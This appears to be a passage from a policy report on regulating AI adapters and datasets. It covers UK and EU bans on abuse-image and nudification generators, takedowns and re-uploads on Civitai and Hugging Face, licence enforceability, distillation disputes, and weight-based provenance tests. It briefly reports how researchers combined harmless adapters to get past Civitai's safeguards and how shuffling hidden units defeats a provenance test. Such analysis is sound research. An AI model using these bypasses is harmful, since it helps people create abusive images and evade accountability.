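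Reviewing these files promptly would also be expensive because they are so easy to make. If people submitted 1,000 adapters a day and each took three hours to test, the government would need 375 examiners working eight-hour days to keep up. With fewer examiners, a backlog would grow, and the delays would themselves restrict what people could publish.

### European free-expression law

Under European law, judges tend to focus less on whether something counts as speech and more on whether the restriction is proportionate. This is because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but lets states restrict it by law where necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect national security or prevent crime.

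The Convention does not forbid prior restraint, but the European Court of Human Rights examines it with particular care. In 1991 the Court ruled on injunctions that had stopped British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret. A European government could probably defend a licence requirement for an unpublished adapter or dataset on similar grounds, but the defence would be much harder to make once copies were circulating abroad.

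## Banning harmful files and removing them from hosting sites

Neither American nor European law protects child sexual abuse images as free expression, so a government can impose an outright ban on a tool for making them. The United Kingdom has passed such a ban, which applies based on what a file is for, regardless of its size or the computing power used to make it. A ban also gives hosting sites a strong reason to delete these files, but they cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

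### Britain's offence for child abuse image generators

Some offenders fine-tune ordinary image generators on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child and sell the resulting models, according to a UK government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found an anonymous webpage with links to models made to depict 128 named victims. Before the act, British law banned the images, including those made with AI, but not the models.

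Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The definition includes "information in electronic form", so an adapter of any size counts as a thing. Companies can also commit the offence, as can their directors if they consented to it or connived at it.

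A training dataset could also qualify. If it consists of abuse images, possessing it is already a crime. If someone collected ordinary photographs of a child to train an abusive adapter, a prosecutor could argue that the collection facilitates creating abuse images. The act also extends an older ban on possessing manuals about child abuse to cover advice on creating abuse images. A set of questions and answers explaining how to create them would probably count.

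The act creates similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offence covers only tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs, while the English offence also covers drawings and cartoons. An adapter that produces abuse images in a cartoon style could therefore be illegal in England but fall outside the new Scottish offence.

Someone who held or supplied a file has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was for and had no cause to suspect. The prosecution does not have to prove that they knew. Someone who received the file without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The person who made the file cannot use either defence, but the prosecution has to show that they made or adapted it for the banned use. The act does not specify how to prove this, so courts will presumably look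 at both the maker's intentions and what the file does.

People who handle these files to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, which regulates online safety. The government can also authorise organisations to hold the models for testing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also covers what British nationals and companies do abroad. Section 72 was still not in force in late August 2026, and there seem to have been no prosecutions under it since.

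### Fake intimate images in British and European law

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, bans making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool for making fake intimate images, but not possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years. The ban applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it on someone without consent. These limits make sense because an adult can consent to such an image, so the tool can have a lawful use. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

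In the European Union, a ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). EU legislators adopted the ban in July through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The new wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activities, without their explicit consent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A parallel provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with a defence under national law for those who act with a legal right, according to Orrick's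 *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European ban depends only partly on a system's intended purpose. The version that legislators agreed on in May also covered companies that market a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* confirms that the final ban extends to providers of general-purpose systems. A company could therefore be liable if its general chatbot creates fake nude images of people on request, even if the company never intended this.

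This ban applies more clearly to services than to files. The AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, and an adapter is less complete than a model. A person who only uploads an adapter may therefore not be marketing an AI system, whereas a website that loads the adapter and makes pictures for visitors clearly operates one. The ban also applies to open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them does not cover prohibited practices. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the final version could clarify whether the ban covers adapters.

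### What a test of purpose can handle

These bans depend on purpose, and advertisements, sample pictures, training images on the defendant's computer and messages to buyers can serve as evidence of it. A prosecutor does not need to count operations or measure test scores.

Adapters that produce child abuse images are unusually well suited to a ban. Unlike adapters that find software flaws, they have almost no legitimate use, so Parliament could list the few exceptions as defences.

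The approach works much less well for adapters with many uses. Suppose one hobbyist trains an adapter on an actress's publicity photographs to make fan art, and another makes an adapter that gets an image generator to draw nudes. A third person loads both and makes a fake nude of the actress. A court could punish the third person for the picture, but neither hobbyist made an adapter for that purpose. The reasonable-person test allows a court to consider circumstances such as whether the first hobbyist posted the file in a forum for sexual deepfakes, but the test does not help if the hobbyist posted the file among other fan art.

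Chen and colleagues tried something similar on the online generator run by Civitai, a large site for sharing image adapters. Despite the site's stated safeguards, they made prohibited images using adapters that others had shared for harmless purposes. They warn that an attacker can also combine a harmless adapter with one that unlocks explicit content.

A legislature could ban every file capable of producing child abuse images, but that would include many general-purpose image generators and much art software. The British government promises that its offence on these images will not criminalise AI developers. That promise depends on keeping the words "for use" in the offence, because a developer usually knows that somebody could misuse a general-purpose model.

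Chen and colleagues propose that sites edit adapters before publishing them. The person uploading an adapter lists the subjects it must not depict, such as nudity or violence. The site's software then adjusts the numbers that connect words in the prompt to parts of the picture, so that a request for a banned subject produces something harmless. The software does not need the original training pictures and takes about 14 seconds per adapter, so one machine could process 1,000 in under four hours. Older methods edit the whole image generator and take from about six minutes to over eight hours.

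This could protect someone who shares an adapter of their own face and does not want strangers to abuse it. It gives much less protection against a malicious uploader, who can keep the original file and post it elsewhere. The researchers did not test the method against someone who trains the edited adapter further, because they expected further training to spoil the adapter's ordinary uses.

### From a report to a re-upload

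Suppose a woman finds an adapter on a hosting site that reproduces her face, with sexual sample pictures beside the download button, and reports the page. The Osborne Clarke summary *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that Britain's new act introduces a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. The duty applies to images, so it probably covers the samples but not the adapter. Her report still puts pressure on the site, because a host that learns it is storing a banned generator avoids liability only by promptly removing the file or blocking access.

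This protection depends on what hosts actually know, so some may conclude that it is safer not to look for harmful files. A site that acts on reports is safe from prosecution for storing a user's file, and the offence does not require it to search for other harmful files.

Next, a moderator has to decide what the file is. The page's title, tags and sample pictures often make this clear. Some training programs also store the most common words from the picture captions inside the adapter. These can reveal the subject's name, but anyone can delete them. If the page shows nothing suspicious, the moderator has to load the adapter and generate pictures. This is unpleasant when the subject is an adult. If the subject is a child, the test may be a crime because it could create an illegal image. A site would need legal permission to run such a test, or could refer the file to an authorised organisation.

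If the moderator decides against the file, the site deletes it and can record its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files have different ones, so the site can check every new upload against its list of recorded hashes within seconds. It could also share the list with other sites, as many companies already do with hashes of known abuse images.

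Exact matching is easy to defeat. Changing a single number in an adapter, or saving it at a different precision, gives it a new hash without visibly changing the pictures. Someone could also merge the adapter into a full image generator and upload that instead. Other techniques can recognise altered files, but they are slower and less certain than comparing hashes.

The woman now has to find each new copy and report it again. If a copy appears on another site, a different moderator has to review it from the beginning, perhaps under different rules. Copies in a private chat group may never be reported, because the members wanted the file.

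### Deepfake adapters on Civitai

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), examined the descriptions of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models and datasets. It found nearly 35,000 model variants designed to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai and many LoRA adapters. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

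ASIS International's *Researchers* reports that people had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each, and that 96% of the variants depicted women. The number of users is unclear, since one person can download many variants and some people may never use them. Many of the descriptions suggested sexual use, but the study could not count the pictures people made with the variants. It also looked only at public pages on well-known sites, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* suggests that the results may show only a small part of the problem.

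Making such an adapter took as few as 20 pictures of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Anyone who owns a suitable card and knows how to use it can therefore remake one with little effort.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people. It had allowed adapters of real people but prohibited sexual images of them, a rule that users could ignore after downloading an adapter. Civitai attributed the change partly to new laws, including the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent.

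Payment companies had also been pressing Civitai, which tightened its rules on sexual content in April to satisfy them. Its card processor still stopped serving it in May because it allowed explicit AI images. A payment company can act faster than a prosecutor because it needs no new law and does not have to prove that any particular file is illegal. It can also push a site to remove lawful material, and the people who made that material cannot challenge the removal in court. But it has power only over sites that need its services. A free volunteer archive has no card payments to lose, and a site that charges can ask for cryptocurrency instead.

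In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users who wanted to keep the banned adapters had uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai removed them. They had coordinated the uploads in a chat group and helped each other find the new copies.

This shows that one site acting alone cannot take a popular collection out of circulation. But 5,000 is only about a seventh of the Oxford team's count. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Civitai had probably gained more such models before the ban and other copies may have gone unnoticed. The new copies were also harder to find and use than the originals on Civitai, which had a searchable gallery and an online generator that let visitors make pictures without a powerful computer.

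### Withdrawn datasets

Datasets have also survived being withdrawn, even when no one was trying to defy the withdrawal. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million pictures of nearly 100,000 people that researchers used to train face recognition. That year Duke University also took down DukeMTMC, surveillance videos of more than 2,000 people on its campus. Both had drawn criticism because the people in them had not agreed to this use.

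In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about a thousand papers that cited these two datasets and a third, and found that researchers kept using the withdrawn data. Copies remained on other sites, models trained on the data were still available, and other groups had already published cleaned or relabelled versions under new names. Many of the researchers who kept using the data worked at universities and published under their own names, so they probably did so more out of convenience and habit than to evade control.

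In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse images. He had flagged more than 3,000 suspected entries by comparing the pictures with hashes of known abuse images and using software to find similar pictures. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of the entries.

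LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. It urged people who held the old version to switch. Replacing the dataset had an advantage over only deleting it, because new users then had no good reason to seek out the original.

The correction did not change copies that people already had, or models trained on them. Also in August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION's data, from Hugging Face without publicly explaining why. Other users kept copies there, and people could still use the adapters made for the model.

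The same problem arises when a laboratory deletes the dangerous answers from a small instruction dataset and publishes the rest. Anyone who trained an adapter on the original dataset still has whatever the adapter learned, and nobody can tell from the new dataset which adapters were trained on the original.

### The chance that nobody re-shares a file

The earlier calculation of how likely a company's customers are to repost an adapter also applies to removal. Suppose N people hold a copy when the site deletes it, and each of them independently has a probability p of posting it publicly again. The chance that a given holder does not post it is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is:

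(1 − p)^N

The table gives this chance for several numbers of holders, including 430, the average number of downloads in the Oxford study.

| Holders | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 430 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

If each person who holds a removed file has a 1% chance of posting it again, the hosting site has a better than even chance of keeping it off only if fewer than 69 people hold it. With 1,000 holders, about ten would be expected to repost it. The true probability is unknown.

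The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose nobody re-shares nine out of ten files, while each holder of the tenth has a 10% chance of re-sharing it. The average chance is still 1%, but a randomly chosen file with 1,000 holders now has about a 90% chance of staying down, compared with 0.004% in the table. Real files probably differ in this way, because collectors have more reason to save an adapter of a famous actress than one of somebody they have never heard of.

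Holders also influence each other. Announcing a ban can lead people to save and re-share files they would otherwise have forgotten, as happened after Civitai's ban. A single dedicated archivist may re-share thousands of files, and the people who download those copies become holders as well. But some holders delete their copies or lose them with an old computer. The formula also leaves out time, and a file that stays down for a year may do much less harm in that year.

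### Making files harder to find

The formula gives only the chance that at least one public copy returns, not how many people will find it or how long it will stay up. Suppose a site takes two days to find and delete each re-upload, and another appears ten days after each deletion. The adapter is then available on that site for two days in every twelve, so someone who looks on a random day has a one in six chance of finding it. A determined person can wait or ask in a chat group, but someone acting on impulse may give up.

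Many people who make sexual deepfakes are probably closer to the second kind. They may not own a suitable graphics card or know how to train an adapter, and they rely on a website to do the work. Closing that website can stop them even if the file survives elsewhere. It may also discourage adapter makers, who lose their audience and any money they earned.

Removal helps least against skilled and patient people, such as those looking for an adapter to write malware. It is much more likely to help a private person whose face appears in an adapter with a dozen downloads. If each downloader has a 1% chance of re-sharing the file, there is about an 89% chance that nobody posts it again.

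## What licence terms can and cannot enforce

A hosting site can delete a file, but it cannot control what people do with the copies they already have. The maker of an adapter or dataset can try to control this with a licence, which is a private permission to copy and use the file on certain conditions, unlike an export licence, which a government issues. A maker can easily write conditions for a file of any size, but enforcing them depends on copyright or contract law, and neither is well suited to small files.

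### Kinds of terms

| Terms | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice |
| Share-alike licence | CC BY-SA | Share modified versions on the same terms |
| Non-commercial licence | CC BY-NC | Do not use the file commercially |
| Responsible-use licence (RAIL) | The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion | Do not use the model for listed purposes, such as giving medical advice |
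| Model maker's own licence | Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 | Begin the name of any derivative model with "Llama" |
| Terms of service | OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms | Do not use the answers to train competing models |

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that responsible-use licences and model makers' own licences commonly require anyone who builds on a model to pass on the original terms. Of the 605,367 Hugging Face models they counted, 63% had a permissive licence and 19% had one written specifically for machine learning.

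Makers also change their terms. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its answers to improve any other large language model. Llama 3.1's licence dropped that ban and added the naming rule.

### An adapter with three sets of terms

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama 3.1 to answer questions about medicines. The training dataset has a licence that forbids commercial use and requires people to share modified versions on the same terms. The hobbyist uploads the adapter to Hugging Face and labels it as MIT-licensed. A start-up then builds a paid app that uses it.

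The terms can disappear at each step. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official page, but other users re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. If the hobbyist used one of those copies, they may never have agreed to Meta's terms. The dataset may have lost its restrictions when somebody copied it into a larger collection with a permissive label.

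The hobbyist then labels the adapter "MIT". Hugging Face displays whatever licence the uploader enters, so "MIT" appears on the page even though the dataset's licence forbids commercial use. The adapter still needs Llama, so a careful user might notice Meta's terms when downloading the base model. If the hobbyist merges the adapter into Llama and uploads the merged model, users have no reason to visit Meta's page.

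Finally, the start-up's programmer names the adapter in a line of code, and the app downloads it automatically. The programmer sees only the MIT label, and the app's customers probably see no licence.

It is also unclear whether the dataset's terms ever applied to the adapter. In the United States, a developer needs no permission for training that counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case. An adapter is a derivative work of the dataset only if the two are substantially similar, and an adapter's numerical weights seldom resemble the answers in a dataset.

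### How often terms survive

The audit closest to this subject is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), in which legal and AI experts traced the origins and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found many datasets without explicit licence documentation and some with permissive labels that did not match the terms of their sources.

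The study of licence drift from Hugging Face to GitHub is much larger. It gathered descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for programs that used any of the 9,112 most popular models. The team checked that each program's code loaded the model, which left 136,375 software projects. They then compared the licences at both ends of each link.

By the team's rules, 17.5% of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model broke the dataset's licence, and 35.5% of 362,424 links from a model to a program broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of programs that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind. The team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86% of the conflicts between models and programs, so most of these conflicts probably came from carelessness rather than from combinations that nobody could lawfully use.

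The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the team treated machine-learning licences. The rate fell to 3.2% when the team used a European Union compatibility table that does not account for those licences' special terms. Also, if a program downloads a model when it runs, its MIT licence may cover only the program's own code, not the model. The higher figure is therefore better evidence that developers lose track of licence terms than that a third of them broke the law.

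*Permissive-Washing* examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels. These licences have the easiest conditions to meet, since each maker only had to include the licence text and a copyright notice. Both were present in 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Even when a dataset was fully documented, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice, and fewer than 6% of applications kept the notice from a fully documented model.

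A missing notice does little harm by itself, but if developers seldom copy a short notice, a list of forbidden uses is unlikely to reach the people who might violate it. Neither study reports separate figures for adapters, and both cover files that attracted some interest from other users, so obscure adapters may well have worse documentation.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including a stranger who never agreed to the licence. This right makes open-source software licences enforceable. In 2008 an American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of such a licence can be liable for copyright infringement. If nobody owns the copyright in a file, however, nobody needs permission to copy it, so conditions on that permission have no force.

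Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably protects neither model weights nor outputs. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has said that a person who only writes a prompt is like someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the machine decides how to carry them out. Companies such as OpenAI also assign their users any rights in the outputs.

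The argument against copyright in weights is similar. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the weights' values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output. One objection is that copyright protects object code, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, but nobody wrote the weights in any comparable form.

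A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. This claim is weak for a base model, because collecting whatever is available on the web involves little creative selection. The maker of an adapter trained on hand-picked examples has a better claim, but would have to show that the weights still reflect that selection, as with the free-speech argument for weights. If an adapter can reproduce a manual, it may contain a protected copy of the text, but that copyright belongs to whoever wrote the manual.

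Copyright protection varies more for datasets than for adapters. If a company's staff wrote 1,000 customer-service answers, the company almost certainly owns the copyright in them. If a model wrote the answers, as Gemini did for *s1*, copyright may cover only their selection and arrangement. A licence on a human-written dataset therefore has a firmer legal basis than a licence on the adapter trained on it.

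Courts have not settled how far licence terms for AI models can be enforced. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence that people were breaking them. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

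### What a contract adds

Model makers can reply that a licence can be enforced as a contract even where copyright does not apply. Most American courts accept that people can agree to a website's terms by using the site, provided the terms are conspicuous. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had bought a database of telephone listings and put it online, even though copyright probably did not cover the listings. Many courts still follow that decision.

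Other courts have held that federal copyright law overrides a contract that tries to create a similar right. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius had transcribed the lyrics but did not own them. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that collected and sold public posts by X's users. The judge objected that X was setting up a private copyright system.

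Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competitors are especially vulnerable to this argument, because they restrict copying and reuse, which copyright law already governs. Such bans also restrict competition, and courts have refused to enforce copyright licences that do this. They add that AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to train on their models' answers. A ban on making fake nude pictures looks less like a substitute for copyright, so courts are more likely to enforce it.

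A valid contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a customer of an AI company agrees not to train competing models on its answers, then posts 10,000 of them online. A rival downloads the file and trains on it. The AI company can close the customer's account and perhaps sue for breach, but the rival never agreed to the terms. Someone who downloads an adapter from a page that no longer shows the adapter's original licence hasn't agreed to that licence either.

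Closing an account is often the most useful remedy because it does not require a court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A company can enforce its terms this way only for models it runs on its own servers.

A legislature can also back licence terms by statute. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, companies that license certain generative models must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on who owns the weights.

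### From bought answers to an instruction dataset

These terms are hardest to enforce against distillation, because a company gives its customers the material it does not want them to train other models on. A developer buys access to a strong model, saves its answers to thousands of questions and keeps the good ones as an instruction dataset. Nothing in the resulting text file prevents someone else from using it.

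*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes several such projects, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams because they pay once for the answer to a difficult question and can then reuse it.

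The terms themselves are open to dispute. In 2024, for example, Google's terms forbade using its services to develop competing models, but it is debatable whether a university's research model competes with Gemini. People who download a public dataset of Gemini's answers may not have accepted Google's terms.

### The September 2026 advisory

American companies had complained about distillation for months before the government named anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of breaking its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such campaigns (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

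A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

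The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have included later versions of V3 and given the wrong period. The error does not refute the broader accusation, which matches Anthropic's complaint about three of the same companies.

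Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Chinese officials had already answered similar complaints. In April, after a White House memo made the same charge, an embassy spokesperson said China opposed the "unjustified suppression" of its companies and took intellectual property seriously (Michigan Public, 2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

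### Breach of terms and breach of law

The advisory calls distillation a legitimate research technique. It most clearly describes a breach of the American companies' terms of use, which is not in itself a crime. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* notes that Anthropic had not accused its Chinese competitors of anything definitively illegal.

Some of the methods might break other laws. Opening accounts under false identities could be fraud, depending on what the person said and how they paid. A trade-secret claim is less promising because the law expressly allows reverse engineering, though it is unsettled whether training on a model's answers counts as reverse engineering. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that neither trade-secret law nor the main computer-fraud statute is likely to stop large, state-linked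 campaigns.

Congress is considering a bill aimed directly at distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April 2026, would require the government to assess foreign attempts to extract the abilities of closed American models and to publish a list of those responsible. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April. Another bill, which is bipartisan, would instead have a federal standards agency write guidance on countering distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026).

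*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the April bill and the government to use the list.

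Sanctions would not require a court to decide whether an AI company's terms are enforceable. Putting a developer on the Entity List could also make it harder for the developer to buy American chips, which is a more serious threat than losing an account. But neither measure would recover answers a company has already collected. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, anyone who downloads the model's open weights benefits from those answers without having agreed to Anthropic's terms.

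## Tracing where an adapter or dataset came from

Sanctions for distillation and lawsuits over licences require evidence of where a model came from. A hospital needs similar evidence before it loads an adapter it found online. Engineers call this evidence provenance. It can show whether a file is the exact one its maker released, or whether it derives from a particular model or dataset. It does not establish what the file does to a model, since authentic and copied files alike can be harmful or harmless.

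### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash, the short string that hosting sites use to recognise removed files, also lets a downloader check that an adapter is an exact copy of the original. The downloader computes the file's hash in under a second, usually with a method called SHA-256, and checks that it matches the one the maker published.

If they don't match, the downloader learns only that something has changed, perhaps a single number that makes no practical difference. Someone can even change nearly every number without affecting the adapter, because the model uses only the product BA. If M is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then:

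(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

A file that stores BM and M⁻¹A looks nothing like the original but has the same effect, apart from rounding. An investigator can still recognise it by multiplying the two matrices in each file and comparing the products.

A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file. The maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If somebody alters the file, the check fails, and they can't make a new signature without the private key. But a signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the file. That person may have stolen the key, or may be a criminal signing an adapter that contains malware.

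The maker can also sign a manifest, a short document that lists the adapter's hash, the base model, the training dataset, the settings and the licence. The signature shows that the maker made these statements but doesn't prove they are true. To test them, someone would have to repeat the training, and even the same training rarely produces an identical adapter, because graphics cards can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

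### Comparing weights

Most models have no such record. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no listed parent. Hugging Face does not verify the parents that uploaders do list. Investigators can often work out a model's parent anyway, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the parent's structure in place.

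One test of whether two models were trained independently uses the order of their hidden units, the thousands of small components inside each layer. Rearranging the units along with their weights does not change a model's output, so their order is arbitrary. Two models trained from separate random starting points will have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matches fall in the same positions. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were independent.

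They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second test lines up the units by how they respond before comparing them. It also detected every related pair the researchers tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact error rate.

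Bin Adil and Aamir built a quicker tool for identifying a model's parent. It samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. They tested 15 models against eight possible parents, for a total of 120 pairs. The tool found the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the eight and reported no false matches in the other 107 pairs.

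The test found no false matches among 107 pairs, but a tool with a true false-match rate of 2.8% would still get that result about one time in twenty. With a 2.8% rate, checking 2.9 million models against a single suspected parent would produce about 80,000 false accusations. The real rate is probably much lower, since the test deliberately included difficult cases. The tool's makers consider a false accusation the worst error it could make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

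The tool can also work out what went into a merged model. Most merging software takes a weighted average of several models, so a sample of the merged weights is approximately the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is a sample from one parent, and the shares w add up to 1. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool recovered the shares to within 0.011. The tool needs samples from the likely parents, and later fine-tuning makes the result less certain.

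If someone has merged an adapter into a public base model, an investigator can subtract the base model's weights to recover the adapter's correction, (α/r)BA, up to rounding error. The investigator can then compare this correction with those of known adapters.

Two projects, MoTHer and Model Atlas, extend weight comparison to whole collections of models. They reconstruct family trees by measuring how far apart the models' weights are and inferring which models came first. Bin Adil and Aamir note that both have trouble with undocumented merges and with distillation.

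Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student model starts from its own weights and learns only from the teacher's answers. To confirm the allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, an investigator would need account records or traces in Kimi's answers.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the resulting curves, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

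Later work suggests caution about such figures. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that a measure of this kind gave overlapping scores to pairs of independently trained models and pairs of different-sized models from the same series. Another existing measure did worse than chance at telling the two groups apart. The paper's own measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, separated them better.

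This shows that a high correlation can be hard to interpret, though it does not clear Huawei. Models from one series may resemble each other because the same team trained them in the same way, even if neither contains the other's weights. A court would need to know what score to expect from models that have a similar history but were not copied from each other.

### Models that investigators can only question

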